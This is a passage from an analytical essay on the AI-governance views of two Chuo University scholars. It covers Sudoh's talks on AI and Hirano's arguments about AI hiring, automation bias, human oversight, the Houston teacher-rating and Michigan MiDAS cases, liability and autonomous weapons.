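In March 2025 Sudoh gave a keynote at a two-day "University ELSI Summit" in Tokyo. Chuo University's *ELSI's Challenges in the Era of Advanced AI*, dated 13 June 2025, reports the talk. He predicted that versatile AI and robots would spread through society and transform government, healthcare, finance, education, transport and defence. He pointed to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that had begun to "reflect" on its reasoning without being explicitly programmed to.

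A few days later, on 21 March, he gave a talk on training people to work with AI. His slides define creativity as a characteristic of human activity, in which a person "intentionally" changes how things are connected. The definitions in his article and his 2024 slides do not include "intentionally". Because the new definition limits creativity to humans, no AI achievement can count against the theory, but the theory is also less useful to a student who wants to know which human skills AI will not replace.

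He then discussed the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a divided group might accept. In an experiment with 439 people in Britain, 56% preferred its drafts to those of a human mediator. Sudoh asked whether the system represented every opinion equally. He concluded that AI could mediate but could not yet chair a discussion, because a chair also has to persuade. He also wondered whether people should ever allow AI to chair one. In feedback collected by the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, an anonymous audience member recalled him making a similar point about schools, that children must master AI and not let it use them.

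On governance, Sudoh mostly calls for better ways to measure whether advanced AI is private, transparent, secure and fair, and for universities to bring together businesses, workers, lawyers, officials and citizens' groups to debate it. His 2025 list of priorities includes aligning the moral reasoning of AI with that of people, and continuing to study several scenarios for AI with general, human-level abilities. In his last lecture at Chuo, on 19 February 2026, he turned to AI agents and robots, according to Chuo University's announcement, *Final lecture of Prof. SUDO* (2026).

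He says much less about what should happen when these measures fail. Neither the article nor the slides from 2022 to 2025 cover who should pay for harm caused by AI, or what penalties a law should contain. He came closest to discussing binding rules in a panel discussion in March 2022, which MIC summarised in *Global Forum on AI Network Society 2022* (2022). The European Union had proposed its AI law the year before. Sudoh said that countries differ in their laws, industries and administrative systems, and that Japan should make this clear to the EU before promoting cooperation. He did not say whether Japan needed such a law.

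## When does Hirano think AI should not decide, and who should answer for harm?

Hirano has written much more than Sudoh about harm from AI. He thinks AI should not make life-changing decisions that depend on context or a value judgement, and his main example is hiring. Students in his first seminar at Chuo's new faculty told him they had failed AI interviews. They did not know why, and some thought they could do nothing about it. Hirano told Science Portal that he wondered why they accepted this, and began reading American legal research on the subject.

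In March 2024 Hirano published *Algorithm Aversion or Automation Bias in AI Hiring* in MIC's policy journal, in his own name. It discussed two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human judgement even where an algorithm predicts better. He worried that complaints about algorithm aversion would distract the public from automation bias.

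### Why a human check can fail

Lawyers use the word "loop" to describe human control of a machine. With a human in the loop, a person makes every final decision. For example, a recruiter reads the AI's ranking of job applicants and then chooses. With a human on the loop, the AI normally decides, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the AI rejects applicants by itself.

Hirano's favourite example of a good human check is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In 1983 Petrov was on duty when an early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The rules required him to rely on the computer, and he had only minutes to decide. But he had learned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar operators could see nothing. He reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused a satellite to register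 missile launches.

In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. Its operators, who had too little training, trusted the system and fired without confirming the target, killing both of the jet's crew.

Both systems had a human in the loop, but Petrov also had a second source of information and a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. A recruiter who sees only an AI's score has neither. Still, distrust is not always safer, since ignoring a real warning can also be disastrous. Hirano acknowledges this in a footnote on Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who recommend finding the right level of trust.

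Hirano draws on psychology to explain why people defer to machines. If they see the AI's answer first, they anchor their own judgement to it and then look for evidence that supports it. They also pay less attention as automation improves. Pilots who rely on automation can also lose the skills they need to take over.

In a lecture to an MIC study group in September 2023, Hirano quoted legal scholars who warn that a human at the end of the process becomes a "rubber stamp". One of them, Ben Green, found that most research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by giving organisations an excuse to use flawed systems and letting them blame junior staff. Hirano agrees with Green's conclusion that anyone who proposes a human check should have to prove that it works.

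Hirano's remedies include training, and requiring reviewers to justify their decisions with more than "the AI said so." He also supports the advice in MIC's guidelines to decide beforehand which points a person must judge. His lecture slides add measures against fatigue and trials of the person and the algorithm working together. The trials seem the most useful because they can show whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, while a reviewer who has to justify a decision can easily invent reasons for agreeing with the machine.

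### The case against preferring people

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who ran experiments that included a task modelled on business school admissions. Participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither, then chose which forecaster their reward would depend on. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They forgave human errors more easily, and so relied on less accurate forecasts.

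Andrew Keane Woods applies a similar argument to public policy in *Robophobia*. Amazon abandoned a hiring system that discriminated against women, and the case became notorious. Woods replies that nobody showed the system was worse than Amazon's human recruiters. If bad publicity makes companies drop an imperfect algorithm, they may go back to people who are more biased. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that human decisions are also often biased and hard to explain. Critics should therefore compare AI with real people, who anchor on irrelevant numbers and look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

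Hirano accepts that people can be unfair to new technology. He cites research by Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who found that judges were more willing to impose liability for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones. But he compares excusing AI bias because humans are also biased to a Japanese joke that a red light is not frightening if everyone crosses together. He says society should correct both human and AI bias. Orchestras addressed human bias with blind auditions, in which the panel cannot see the player, and hired more women as a result.

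Hirano responds in the same way to the objection that people do not explain their decisions either. Universities once passed or failed a thesis with little explanation. Now they set criteria in advance, several examiners mark it, and a committee approves the result. He thinks AI should meet this rising standard.

These replies rebut anyone who wants to excuse biased AI, but they do not answer Woods, whose point is about which imperfect option to use now. If an algorithm treats women somewhat unfairly and recruiters treat them worse, promising to improve both does not help a woman applying today.

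### Who has to prove that AI is better?

Hirano's main reply is that the argument about algorithm aversion assumes AI is more accurate, and that nobody has proved this in hiring. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to replace human decision-makers. In his view, they must not only produce evidence but also persuade the people affected.

He relies partly on the economist Hideo Owan, who told Hirano's Study Group in 2018 that AI improves predictions about staff only slightly and makes large errors about individuals. Even a big company has too few personnel records for reliable predictions. Hirano also objects to systems that find correlations without explaining them. In a well-known American example, an algorithm identified being called Jared and having played lacrosse at school as the best predictors of success.

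Hirano wants companies that claim AI does better than people to carry out regular internal audits, publish the results and let outside researchers test the claim. He also proposed independent audits and plain-language explanations in his memorandum. He would ask for much less from a system that sorts cucumbers by shape.

Hirano does not put the same burden on human recruiters. He wants them to use fair criteria and give reasons where necessary, but they do not have to prove that they choose better than AI. One of his own arguments against AI hiring makes this difficult to defend, because it applies to human recruiters too. In Science Portal's *The AI Act, Part 2* (2026), he said that AI hiring may be "closer to fortune-telling than science", because companies do not know how the applicants they rejected would have performed over 30 years.

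There is still a good reason to audit AI more strictly. One system can repeat the same mistake with every applicant at every company that buys it, while different recruiters make different mistakes. But this does not justify assuming recruiters are more accurate. It would be fairer to test both on the same applications.

### The applicant with a six-month gap

Hirano also argues that some tasks are unsuitable for AI because they require a standard instead of a rule. "Do not exceed 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and a machine can apply it consistently. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and applying it requires weighing the weather, the traffic and anything else that matters.

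Suppose a company sets its software to reject every applicant with an employment gap of more than six months. One applicant stopped working to have a child and is now able and keen to return. The software rejects her before anyone considers her ability. A person reading the whole application might understand the gap and invite her to an interview.

The rule can also discriminate without mentioning sex. If 200 women and 200 men apply, and 40 of the women and 10 of the men have such a gap, the software rejects 20% of the women and 5% of the men. Hirano notes that a result like this could break American employment law. He cites research suggesting that about half of companies automatically reject people with these gaps.

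The example is a strong argument against the filter but a weaker one against AI, because a person wrote the rule and a recruiter ordered to follow it would reject the same woman. Current language models can read an explanation of childcare leave and take it into account. Hirano anticipated this in 2024, writing that better AI could change his conclusions and that he hoped language models would fix some of the faults. In 2026 he still said that AI cannot fully understand context, which is now too sweeping. But if the application form has no space to explain a gap, neither a model nor a recruiter can consider the reason.

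Some of the other limits he describes are more likely to last. A system cannot use information that nobody recorded, and past data may be a poor guide to an unprecedented event such as a pandemic recession. Several of these limits come from Coglianese and Lai, who also think AI suits some tasks and not others, so Hirano and his opponents agree more than his article suggests.

### Can an accurate system still be wrong?

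Hirano objects on ethical grounds that AI does not treat someone as an individual if it rejects them because similar people performed badly. This objection would apply even to a system that predicted better than people. He cites Kant's principle that we should not treat people merely as means, and Margot Kaminski's argument that applicants need a chance to say how they differ from the group.

He gives the example of the American no-fly list, which mixed up people with similar names. Senator Edward Kennedy was repeatedly delayed at airports because of it, and the government would not explain its decisions or give people a proper way to correct mistakes. Because the list was inaccurate, it is not a pure test of the ethical argument, but it shows why people need reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them.

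There is some evidence that applicants feel the way Hirano expects. In a 2021 Japanese survey that he showed in his lecture, Yamashita and colleagues found that people felt interviewers judged their individuality better when no AI took part. People were also more willing to accept the result. The researchers cautioned that the answers might change if people knew more about the benefits of AI interviews.

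This is his best argument, because it does not depend on the weaknesses of today's AI. But recruiters also judge people by category, such as when they favour graduates of famous universities. An AI system that gave reasons and allowed a real appeal might respect applicants more than a recruiter who did neither. The argument therefore supports a right to an explanation and an appeal more clearly than a ban on AI decisions.

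### What the Houston court decided

Hirano often cites a case about teachers in Houston, Texas. From 2011 to 2015, the school district rated teachers partly with an algorithm that compared their students' progress on tests with the state average. For some of that time, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

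The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that the software company SAS kept its code secret even from the school district, which did not check the teachers' scores. The teachers' expert had more access than the teachers did but still could not reproduce the results. The district would not promptly correct an error it found in one score. To do so, it would have had to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

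Hirano told Science Portal that the court ruled the algorithm could no longer be used. He wrote in his March 2025 slides that the court had found the lack of explanation unconstitutional, though he also linked to a news report about a settlement. Both descriptions overstate the ruling. In May 2017 the court decided only whether the district could win without a trial. It let one claim proceed, that the teachers had no fair way to challenge their scores, and ruled for the district on the others.

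The two sides settled that October. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers. The AFT, the national teachers' union, said in its press release *Federal Suit Settlement* that the restriction lasts as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

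The ruling supports Hirano on secrecy. The court wrote that if a public body bases major employment decisions on secret algorithms that prevent a fair hearing, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The ruling supports him less on accuracy, because the court allowed governments to use "blunt tools" even if they produce only marginal results. The case also concerned a public employer and teachers with a legal interest in keeping their jobs, so an applicant rejected by a private company could not rely on the same argument.

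### How Michigan's fraud system failed

The other American case in his slides is MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Hirano writes that 93% of its findings were wrong, a figure that comes from a review of some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that officials had reviewed 22,427, of which 20,965 were not fraud. WKAR (2017) reported that a wider review reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases, or 70%.

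Michigan's reviews also provide a rough test of human checks. The 93% applied to cases that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had also reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part, and had overturned 47.5% of them. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But a process that wrongly accuses people almost half the time is a poor safeguard, as Hirano would expect.

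MiDAS also illustrates his distinction between rules and standards. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software used logic trees, which are chains of fixed questions and consequences. If claimants did not return a questionnaire, it found that they had committed fraud. People fail to return forms for many innocent reasons, and deciding whether someone meant to deceive requires judgement. Hirano's broad definition of AI includes simple automation like this, but the case offers little evidence about systems that can interpret language.

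In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) described how people lost wages, homes and cars, and how some went bankrupt. In January 2024, after almost nine years, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

Hirano's slides describe a separate lawsuit against officials and contractors, but stop at a 2019 appeal ruling. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that this ruling only allowed the claims about fair procedure to continue. The officials later won and did not have to pay, although the state paid. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, held that the four remaining claimants had not shown that two supervisors broke any clearly established law.

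### Who should answer for harm?

Hirano thinks the people and companies behind an AI system are responsible for the harm it causes. In his lecture he borrowed the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa's comparison of an algorithm's makers to Dr Frankenstein, who was responsible for his monster. People choose the training data and decide which features matter, so they cannot blame the machine.

Proving their fault is harder. A person who sues over an AI decision may need the source code to show that the system made an error, but the company can refuse to disclose it as a trade secret. Hirano's article mentions court orders that protect confidential material and neutral experts who examine it. His lecture slides suggest that a judge could inspect the code in private. These measures would let a court investigate without giving the code to competitors.

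He also suggests, more cautiously, that employers and AI vendors should have to prove their systems are sound, since they hold the information. American discrimination law already works somewhat like this. A worker first shows that a neutral requirement, such as the six-month rule, excludes one group more than another. The employer must then show that the business needs the requirement.

The Houston case suggests why shifting the burden of proof could be effective. The district could not check its own scores because SAS would not share the code. If employers had to defend such scores in court, they would have a strong reason to buy only from vendors that allowed inspection. But if judges are already harsher on new machines, as Rachlinski and Wistrich's finding suggests, shifting the burden could make companies pay even where a person would have done no better.

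Hirano rejects a lower standard for start-ups. He told Science Portal that courts hold a small family restaurant liable for food poisoning just as they would a large food manufacturer, because the customer is equally ill. Similarly, a student who loses a job opportunity because of a bad AI system suffers the same harm whether a start-up or a large company supplied the system.

His book *Robot Law*, published in 2017 with new editions in 2019 and 2024, deals with autonomous machines more generally. Hirano cites it for its accounts of the human loop, predictive policing and the dangers of automated nuclear retaliation. Science Portal's short description covers the book's use of films as case studies. Neither the citations nor the description identifies who he thinks should pay if an autonomous machine causes harm and nobody was careless.

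### Weapons, umpires and films

Hirano applies much of the same reasoning to weapons. In 2026 he argued that an autonomous weapon might attack civilians or friendly troops, and that nobody would know how to correct it if its decision could not be understood. His article gives the example of an old man with an assault rifle in Afghanistan. A machine might classify him as a fighter, while a person might notice his sheep and know that local shepherds carry guns for protection.

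In his lecture, Hirano took a passage about the ethics of autonomous weapons and replaced "killing" with "hiring". The comparison makes the point about dignity vivid but exaggerates the similarity, because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere or win an appeal. The counterargument is also stronger for weapons. Hirano uses the film *RoboCop* to raise with his students the possibility that a robot soldier might be more humane than a human one if it could identify civilians more accurately. Better recognition would weaken his shepherd example, but not his objection to weapons that nobody can predict or explain.

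Hirano accepts AI making mechanical decisions, such as whether a tennis ball is out or a baseball pitch is a strike. Promotions and hiring are different because they involve value judgements. He says that data cannot fully capture what the baseball player Shohei Ohtani contributes to a team through leadership and inspiration. He also praises an umpire's discretion in his 2025 slides. After Ohtani reached 50 home runs and 50 stolen bases in a season, the umpire did not penalise the pitcher for taking longer than the permitted 15 seconds to throw to the next batter.

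Hirano argues that fiction can give useful warnings, in reply to some opponents who complain that science fiction has prejudiced the public against robots. In the *Terminator* films, machines imitate people's voices to deceive their families, and criminals can now use AI to do the same. But one correct prediction does not show how often films are right, and fiction is better at helping people imagine a harm than at showing how likely it is. Hirano uses Kafka's *The Trial* to help people imagine a harm, comparing its hero, who is arrested and executed without explanation, to people whom an algorithm rejects without giving a reason.
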